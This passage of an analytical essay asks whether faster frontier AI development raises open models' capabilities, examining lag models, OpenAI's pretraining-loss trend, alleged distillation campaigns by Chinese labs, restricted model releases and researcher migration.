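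Suppose the dependent follower can manage at most 2.5 points a month. If the leader moves at 3 points a month, the follower eventually falls another half point behind each month, and its lag grows by two months every year. The dangerous ability becomes open around month 15.4. If the leader moves at 5 points a month instead, it builds a far larger lead, but the ability becomes open only about five days sooner, around month 15.3.

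With a ceiling on followers' speed, the ratchet objection applies only to acceleration they can match. Speeding up from 2 points a month to 2.5 raises the open level, but speeding up further barely raises it more. Defenders of the lead therefore have a reason to prefer a much faster leader to a slightly faster one, if they are confident they know where the ceiling is. If their estimate was too low, the leader would speed up expecting to pull away, but the followers would speed up too.

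### How followers can advance without copying

A steady lag can also arise with no copying of the leader's models at all. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled this before the current dispute. In their model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on training compute and how efficiently that spending turns into performance:

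performance = f(investment)

The function f improves over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing. This has an "access effect", which lowers the price of any given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance each budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Small developers can therefore reach levels that only large ones could once afford, but by then the large ones have reached higher levels. The biggest spenders keep finding new abilities first, and smaller developers get them later.

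Figures in the paper allow a rough calculation of the lag this would produce. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and better algorithms had halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates double a developer's effective compute every 3.6 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the same algorithms and the same growth rate needs 3.3 doublings to reach the leader's present effective compute, which takes 12 months. It would stay 12 months behind for as long as the rates held.

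The measured lag is shorter than the predicted one. Followers may be making up the difference by learning from the leaders or by using their chips better. But the calculation uses a rate of algorithmic progress taken from image recognition, and faster progress in language models would by itself shorten the predicted lag, so the calculation is too crude to show how much followers learn from the leaders.

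The model is more useful for showing that the effect on the follower depends on how the leader speeds up. Buying more compute moves the leader further ahead without changing the follower's progress, whereas finding a better algorithm also raises the follower's level once the algorithm gets out. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, then note that large developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms to themselves. Both widen the gap without raising the open level. Racing therefore raises the open level mainly through ideas, data and models that spread beyond the leader, and much less through the leader's spending.

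Even in this model, the value of a permanent lead is limited. Handwriting recognition has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better system hardly matters. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. Once an open model is good enough to help with a particular attack, a far better closed model does not remove the danger, though it may help with the defence. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the time between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread as the critical period for preparing, which is L in the first equation.

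### The speed-up of 2024

The leaders have changed speed at least once, so some of this can be checked against what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of capability began rising roughly two to three times faster when reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

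In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist also finds that the frontier's slope on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. This happened because OpenAI accelerated and took the lead, so its models set the frontier. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025.

Dborin's average lag for open models stayed nearly flat after 2024, although the 17-benchmark analysis found some growth. If open models were mostly independent of the leaders and kept their old pace, they should have fallen steadily further behind once the leaders were improving twice as fast. They did not, which counts against the simplest version of the view that the leaders' pace makes no difference.

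But the followers sped up too, because they also adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. If they were about to find the method anyway, they would have sped up at nearly the same time as OpenAI, and the lag would have stayed short without any help from o1. The steady lag is therefore consistent with either a ratchet or a shared discovery.

Follower progress has not been a delayed copy of the leaders' progress either. If it were, open developers could never advance faster than the leaders had a few months before. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai improved faster at their peak than the American companies did. scaling01 suggested that catching up is easier than going first, that developers can tune models to well-known tests, that distillation helps, and that these were the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, so their bets may have paid off. An equation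 in which followers close a fraction of the gap allows such bursts.

### OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining

Another possible speed-up came on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss is the error that pretraining reduces, so lower is better. Pachocki wanted developers to have a shared measure to base safety standards on, and thought this was worth letting competitors see OpenAI's position more clearly.

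METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures").

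Using this number as the new v in the equations would be a mistake. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The omission can be very large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

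Since February, by contrast, loss has fallen quickly with no matching change in capability scores. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own has a break in its trend at that time. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, and that this second skill can raise test scores when loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have relied more on one skill in some periods and more on the other in others.

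The first equation also rules out a sevenfold increase in how fast measured capability rose. If v had gone from 2 to 14 points a month and the lag had stayed at four months, open models would have ended up 56 points behind, but Mozilla put the gap on Epoch AI's index at five points on September 1.

The break may not mark a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. If so, the frontier jumped and will return to roughly its old pace. Anthropic's loss had kept improving before 2026, and according to Techkoll its improvement sped up less clearly than OpenAI's, which fits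 gw's explanation well.

Followers would still catch up with a single jump by the leader. In the model, the extra gap from the jump halves in 2.8 months if the follower is dependent, 5.5 months if it is half-dependent, and more than four and a half years if it is mostly independent. Once that gap has closed, the open level is higher by the full size of the jump than it would have been without it. We can therefore also measure followers' dependence by how quickly they absorb one large advance, even if the leader does not stay fast.

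### What the lag has done since

The frontier has probably sped up in 2026, though far less than sevenfold. The top score on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models rose from 144.6 points in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. At that speed, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 equals 6.4 months, close to the six months that Epoch AI calculated under its stricter definition of catching up. In July, scaling01 put Anthropic's recent trend at 18 points a year, or 25 if an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is included. Moonshot was gaining 14 points a year and Z.ai 16. If those rates had continued, the gap would have grown by between 2 and 11 points a year.

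Open models have not fallen further behind in time since then. By Raschka's count, the lag was 93 days on December 3, about the same as when Kimi K3 came out in July. The best open model had therefore matched a closed model from early September, about half a year after the break in OpenAI's loss, so open models have already matched some of the progress that closed models made after the break.

Mozilla also found no sign that open models were falling further behind. It used METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It put the lag at about 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. On the closed trend, 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

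These results are mild evidence both that followers depend on the leaders and that they have not hit a ceiling, but neither conclusion is safe yet. In the illustration above, the lag grew by only two months a year when the leader was slightly too fast for its followers, and ten months of noisy data could easily hide that. Kimi K3 was also almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, so Moonshot may have kept up partly by using more of its own compute.

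OpenAI could run a more direct test by measuring the loss of successive open base models on the same unseen code. Mowshowitz cautions that developers split text into tokens differently, which makes such scores hard to compare between them, but OpenAI would only need to compare each Kimi or DeepSeek model with its predecessor. If the open models' loss began falling faster several months after OpenAI's did, that would suggest their developers were learning from the leader. A common cause would be more likely if both changes began at the same time.

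## How much open models gain from distilling frontier models

Distillation is the most direct way for open developers to learn from the leaders, since they can train on a stronger model's outputs without having its weights or knowing how it works. American officials and AI companies often cite distillation as a main reason for China's rapid progress, while several researchers who train open models think it helps much less. The disagreement matters for the ratchet objection because distillation works only if somebody has already built a stronger model.

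### From a prompt to a trained model

The developer starts by choosing prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing a large program. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a collection usually contains around a million prompts, and that getting good ones is now often the hardest part. The best prompts come with an environment where the new model can later attempt the task itself, such as a copy of the program and its tests.

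The developer sends these prompts to the stronger model (the teacher) through its programming interface (API). Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are much more useful than answers alone, so many American companies hide that reasoning from users. Some distillers try to get around this restriction and the rules on who may have an account.

The developer then filters the teacher's answers, for example by running code against tests, comparing mathematics with known solutions, and discarding duplicates. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the answers that remain. Fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers instead of ordinary text.

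"Distillation" originally had a stricter meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the method published under that name in 2015 trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. If the teacher gives one word a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent, the student learns both numbers at once. APIs do not expose enough information for this, so the student sees only the word the teacher wrote and needs many examples to learn the probabilities.

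After fine-tuning, the developer still has to do reinforcement learning, and the teacher can help by writing practice tasks or grading attempts. It can also clean data for pretraining. These indirect uses make it hard to say where distillation ends. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to build a small program for turning PDFs into clean text, uses that program to prepare a large dataset, and trains a new model on the result. Whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT depends mostly on how distillation is defined.

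### The scale of the alleged copying

The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. It attributed the accounts to the three companies based on network addresses, technical records and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

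In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American technology policy group SCSP, collects the accusations.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, images |
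| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP's headline figures of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts match the combined totals from Anthropic's two disclosures. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

The activity attributed to Alibaba lasted from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic says a campaign is recognizable from the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one request for carefully reasoned data analysis. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within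 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. Just Security, an online journal on law and policy, writes that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Toner notes that all three American companies treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Whether it is also theft is disputed, because copyright does not protect model output as it does software, but the answer has little bearing on how much the followers gained.

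Lambert estimated that the exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Olmo 3, an open American model that he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable fine-tuning data, so he thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Most of it would have gone to MiniMax, and he called DeepSeek's share negligible.

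That last judgement may be too dismissive. Under Lambert's assumption, 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. But DeepSeek spread its exchanges over several purposes, and Lambert thought they looked like the work of a small team running an experiment.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

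Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days was "Guinness World Record stuff" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry also pointed to the short interval. It said that the accusations lacked actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

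Xian's timeline leaves out the days Fable 5 was available in June. Anthropic first released the model that month, withdrew it on June 12 because of American export controls, and restored it on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A distiller could therefore also have used the model for up to twelve days in June. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that this is long enough to collect a lot of data.

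It is much less clear that Moonshot would have had time to use it. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. He concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3. Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, probably with Fable as the main source, but was "nothing close to the whole story".

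Older Claude models are a more likely source. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users noticed in January that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. According to mtslive in *Moonshot's Red Queen*, K3 still does. Models tend to pick up this habit when they learn to predict text that a teacher model wrote. The habit suggests that some of Claude's output reached Moonshot's training data, but it doesn't show how much that output helped.

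### What the experiments measure

DeepSeek provided the best public evidence of the benefit when it distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and GPQA Diamond, the mathematics and science tests used earlier for R1, and on MATH, which has easier mathematics problems.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
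| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of its teacher's ability. The smallest did well only on the easier mathematics. Its science score overstates its ability, because guessing alone would earn 25 percent on GPQA's four-choice questions. It beat chance by about 9 points, compared with 37 for the largest student and 47 for R1.

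In general, a student model readily learns a way of working, such as writing out the steps of a calculation, if it has enough capacity and plenty of examples. It learns facts less well, because the examples cover only a tiny part of the teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of abilities.

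The saving in compute also depends on the test. For the distilled Qwen models, Epoch AI finds that reaching a given GPQA score took several times less pretraining compute than it would have without distillation, and that the saving on MATH was larger by multiple powers of ten. This difference makes it risky to generalise from either test. For a broader measure, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

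Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for the tenfold shortage that many open developers face. On the figures from Pilz and colleagues used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays 12 months behind. If distillation made its compute go four times as far, the lag would fall to about five months. This is close to the measured lag, but the agreement means little, because four is only an example of "several-fold" and the underlying rates are rough.

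Other improvements can be just as large. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert reports that Moonshot credits changes to K3's design, training and data with making it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. Some of the data may have come from distillation, but the design changes did not, and Lambert concludes that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

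### The case that distillation is a main channel

Anthropic maintains that the advances of the accused companies "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies national security, makes the fullest argument for this view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It points out that the companies are skilled, well funded and under intense competition, and that they went to great lengths to access Claude. It argues that this effort would be a remarkable mistake if distillation were not helping them.

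The effort shows that the companies expected some benefit, but a small one would have been enough. Mowshowitz observes that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little. Companies that cannot buy all the chips they want also have a reason to spend money on distillation, because the teacher model's developer supplies the computing power to run it. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute.

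CNAS also argues that China has few companies selling expert-written data and practice environments, so its developers may depend on American models instead. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, suspects that Chinese developers prefer models, as Zyphra does, because they are far cheaper than human experts. He writes in a June 2026 essay that American laboratories do something much like distillation with people, paying mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, and Millidge thinks a domestic industry selling their data could grow quickly if developers needed one.

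A Chinese data industry may already be growing. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand recall that Chinese laboratories seemed to buy very little outside data when the two visited in April. By July, they were hearing of new Chinese companies that sold it. Brand cautions that the laboratories may not have told them everything.

CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the benefit of distillation directly. Doing so would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders do not have the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and programming are easier to distil, but developers with limited compute may also focus on the skills that customers pay for.

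### Whether a model's own practice matters more

Millidge argues that distilled data is mostly useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from. A few good examples from a stronger model can help it solve the problem some of the time. The large gains then come from training on its own attempts. Copying another model's attempts is a poor substitute, because the algorithm has to adjust what this model tends to do.

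A developer without a teacher model can instead have its own model try each problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts and repeat. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, 100 attempts give it an 87 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. This wastes compute, as Millidge admits, but R1-Zero had already learned to reason without a teacher's examples. He thinks the main difficulties are building varied practice tasks, keeping models from cheating on them and grading reliably. He therefore expects that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

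Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, but he describes its benefits as "jagged". When a developer enters a field where it has little experience, some data from the leading model can produce a big jump. His example is a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. In mathematics and ordinary programming, open developers are already strong and have many models to learn from. Lambert estimates that a laboratory can gain "a few months on a specific domain".

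Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, takes the opposite view in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He argues that the advantage from distillation has grown with reinforcement learning, because Chinese labs can use frontier models as teachers instead of building practice environments from scratch. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that grading them all with a model such as Fable would be extremely expensive and slow. A purpose-built grader might also work better.

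The expense may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Thompson says GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens. At that price, it would cost $3 million for the model to read 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, which is about the number of exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Agents' attempts can be much longer, though, and the model's output costs extra. Speed is a stronger objection than expense because, as Brand explains, the grader has to keep up with the training run, so developers want a small, fast one on or near their own chips.

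Thompson's argument is stronger for practice tasks than for grading. Anthropic says some distillers collect tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and both Lambert and Millidge consider good tasks one of the scarcest ingredients. A frontier model could therefore help a follower's reinforcement learning a good deal by supplying tasks, even if it graded none of the attempts.

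Millidge, Lambert and Brand all work on open models, and their employers or former employers distil, so they have reasons to understate how much distillation helps. Anthropic may overstate it because it wants tighter export controls. But the technical evidence supports the researchers' main point, that copying a model's answers is not enough to match it. As Lambert and Brand note, if it were enough, anyone could match K3 by training on its outputs, and few developers have come close.

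### How much a better teacher adds

The ratchet objection depends on whether followers learn more when the leaders' models improve. In Gan's equation they do, because diffusion grows with the gap. Research on distillation only partly supports this. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. One of the leading open collections of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Chinese model, and many people have tried and failed to improve on that collection by using newer, stronger models. Nobody knows why, though the students' earlier training may fit the old teacher better.

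If this holds generally, a follower could get much of the benefit from models it already has, and further advances by the leaders would add little through distillation. The exception is skills that older models lack. No number of answers from QwQ-32B will teach a student model to run a long software project, so a follower that wants examples of that has to get them from a model that can do it. MiniMax's switch to Anthropic's newest model fits this, since MiniMax was seeking coding and tool-use skills.

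Once one open developer's model has learned a skill from a frontier model, other developers can acquire the skill without access to the frontier model. Anyone can distil an open-weight model, and no company can stop them by suspending their accounts. Thompson notes that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Chinese models to give its own model a start in reinforcement learning, and Lambert says that NVIDIA's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones. Thompson calls this "distilling the distillation". Blocking most distillers would therefore do little to limit the capability of open models if one capable developer still distilled a frontier model and published the weights.

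### When Anthropic held its best models back

A leader can try to prevent distillation by limiting who uses its models, and events in 2026 provided an accidental test of this approach. On April 7, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work on software security. The public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out in June, and then lost access for 19 days when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. If followers depended heavily on access to the best model, their progress should have slowed.

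Open models' progress did not visibly slow. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the leading open model in June and that Kimi K3 overtook it in July, scoring within three points of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's index, SCSP gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3, a gap of 5 points, compared with an average of 8 earlier in the year. Mowshowitz writes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

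This is weak evidence that access makes no difference, because Anthropic held back only one family of models while its older models and its rivals' models remained on sale. Almost all the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba took place between the restriction of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, so large-scale distillation continued throughout that period. The episode tests the effect of losing access to the best model, and provides little evidence about the effect of losing access to all of them.

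Three months is also short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, and Moonshot may have collected most of K3's training data before April, so any slowdown would show up mainly in later models. K3 was nearly three times the size of Kimi K2, an increase that could easily hide the effect of losing a teacher model. The index scores are too imprecise to show a delay of a month or two anyway.

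Comparing individual skills is a little more informative. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing exploits in the British and American tests described earlier. Lack of access to Mythos Preview could explain this gap, but so could the difficulty of writing exploits. By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot had filtered its training data. If the restriction delayed Moonshot, the delay was probably short.

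### Restricted release as a policy

mtslive suggests that followers' lag may run from the time a leader finishes pretraining a new model, whatever the date of its release. Pretraining of Mythos ended in February, and K3 appeared five months later. One pair of dates cannot establish this. If it is right, though, withholding a model gives defenders a head start without buying them any additional time, and each month of restricted access uses up part of the same five.

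A company also can't hide everything about a private model. Every other laboratory learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview that such a model was possible, and as with o1, that knowledge can be useful in itself. The leading companies also use private models to train public ones. Lambert says that Anthropic once made a version of Claude Sonnet that surpassed the larger Opus, partly by distilling unreleased versions of Opus into it. Anyone who distils the public model then gets some of what it learned from the private one.

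A company that withholds its models gives up revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access soon. If these labs did keep their best models to themselves, they might use them to run their own software businesses. Semafor points out that this would solve the distillation problem but also turn AI companies into conglomerates with an enormous advantage over almost every other business.

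Kevin Xu, an investor and writer whom Lambert quotes, thinks the leaders may even be better off if distillation continues. He argues that followers who rely on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off would help America in the short term but could produce stronger rivals later. Moonshot's inventions suggest that some followers have already learned a good deal. If they lost access to frontier models, they would need more trial and error and would spend more on compute, which would delay their next models but not stop them.

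## How researchers and informal contact spread frontier techniques

A follower can avoid much of the trial and error by hiring someone who has already done it elsewhere. Toner told senators that researchers who change jobs often carry AI companies' private techniques to other companies and countries. Followers can also learn from conversations, firms that supply several laboratories, and theft. Most of the evidence concerns hiring. It suggests that hiring helps followers but isn't essential, and that the leaders attract more people than they lose.

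### What people know that papers leave out

Papers mostly report what worked, while a researcher who helped build a model also remembers what failed. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier had ten ideas to test, at a month each, and needed 5.5 months on average to find the one that worked. If it hires someone who has seen four of the wrong ideas fail, the average falls to 3.5 months. If the new hire has seen the right idea work, the search takes one month.

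Some of this knowledge is about training at large scale. Developers try ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but a setting that suits a small model, such as how much each correction changes the weights, can make a large model's training unstable. The error may shoot up partway through, forcing the developer to return to an earlier saved copy. DeepSeek thought it worth reporting that it never had to do this with V3. Someone who has trained models of that size knows which settings are safe and can recognise the first signs of instability.

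A sense of what to try next is the hardest thing to write down, and people usually acquire it by working alongside others who have it. An analyst quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) calls this kind of knowledge "the tacit layer" and expects it to stop spreading if crossing borders becomes harder for researchers.

### Hiring from frontier laboratories

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in September 2025, and on December 17 the Chinese company Tencent named him chief AI scientist and head of its new departments for language models and AI infrastructure, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Chinese media speculated that his pay could exceed 100 million yuan (about $14 million), which Tencent dismissed as a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. Tencent later hired another OpenAI researcher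 to lead its work on models that handle both images and text, The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team* reports.

Hiring Yao has not yet made Tencent one of the leading open-weight developers. A year is a short time to rebuild a research department, so his knowledge may still prove valuable.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and had also interned at Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His American training probably helped him a great deal, but the particular techniques he saw at Google and Meta were several years old when he founded the company in 2023. His career therefore provides little evidence about what followers gain from the leaders' latest advances, which is what the ratchet objection is about.

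### Whether DeepSeek needed people from the frontier

DeepSeek is a better test, because R1 came so close to o1. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used a public database of research papers to trace the careers of people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose affiliations they found, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

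Most of the American institutions on the list are universities. The list includes Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so DeepSeek seems to have matched o1 in mathematics without hiring anyone who had worked on o1.

The database takes people's affiliations from their publications, so it could miss someone who published nothing while at OpenAI. The list also includes a cancer centre, a children's hospital and a maker of fuel cells, which suggests the software confused some DeepSeek researchers with other people of the same name. Such errors would probably make American links look more common than they are.

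A June 2026 update from Stanford's Hoover Institution added DeepSeek's two later papers and found a similar pattern. Of 271 people with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had an American affiliation, and this group was the most cited. Most of them are now in China.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then strengthen a rival. That may be true, but this training has little to do with racing. Stanford would teach machine learning no matter how fast OpenAI advanced, and a year at an American university doesn't reveal what OpenAI is working on.

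### Which way people move

Researchers also move towards the leaders. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019 and had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of researchers are going back to China, so the rate of return may be higher for those who started later.

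The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, including Moonshot, and two took senior posts at large technology companies. Even if few researchers return, they can therefore still matter, because a follower has to learn a technique only once.

A larger study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2025. Among those with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked in the country, up from 57 percent in 2022. Even so, the United States had 2,145 more of these researchers than it had produced, and China had 1,729 fewer.

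Those figures compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so they omit anything in between. Yao, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing before working at OpenAI, would count as a Chinese researcher working in China, the same as someone who never left. The study is good evidence of where researchers end up, but not of how many return with recent knowledge of the frontier.

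Pay helps explain why many researchers stay in America. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. But junior salaries are a poor guide to what a Chinese company would offer someone who had led a project at OpenAI. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the best-paid specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year.

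According to the same report, people move quickly between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. If one Chinese developer learns a technique from an American hire, its rivals may soon be able to hire people who know it too.

American open-weight developers can recruit from frontier labs even more easily than Chinese developers can. Amazon or NVIDIA can hire someone from OpenAI without asking them to change country or language, and can then publish the weights of any model that person helps build. Studies of migration to China don't cover these hires.

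### Conversation and shared suppliers

Conversation leaves few records, so there is little evidence of how much it contributes. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways techniques spread, and it heard through gossip that Anthropic had quickly reproduced reasoning models. Conferences give people from rival laboratories a chance to talk. NeurIPS accepted papers from 25,677 authors in 2025. Of those the Carnegie study traced, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States.

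Informal contact probably helps companies near the leaders most. Epoch AI points out that companies also learn from others in the same region, which favours the cluster of rich laboratories around San Francisco. Rumours that spread there may speed up work on frontier models before helping developers in Beijing.

Epoch AI also cites an economic study of how much companies gain from one another's research by any route. When other firms working on similar technology spent 10 percent more on research, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent. That is a substantial benefit, though market value is only a rough measure of technical progress.

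Suppliers can pass on know-how without revealing a customer's data. A firm that has written thousands of practice tasks for one laboratory knows which skills that laboratory wants in its next model and which kinds of task it keeps ordering. The firm can use that experience when it works for another customer.

In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. She doesn't connect the breach to a Chinese developer, so it is evidence that followers could obtain such data, but not that they have used it.

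### Theft of trade secrets

An employer can legally hire a rival's researcher for their skill and experience, but the researcher cannot legally hand over the rival's trade secrets. This rule is hard to enforce when a secret fits in a sentence. Cases that reach court tend to involve copied files, which leave evidence, so they are a poor guide to how often people pass on secrets from memory.

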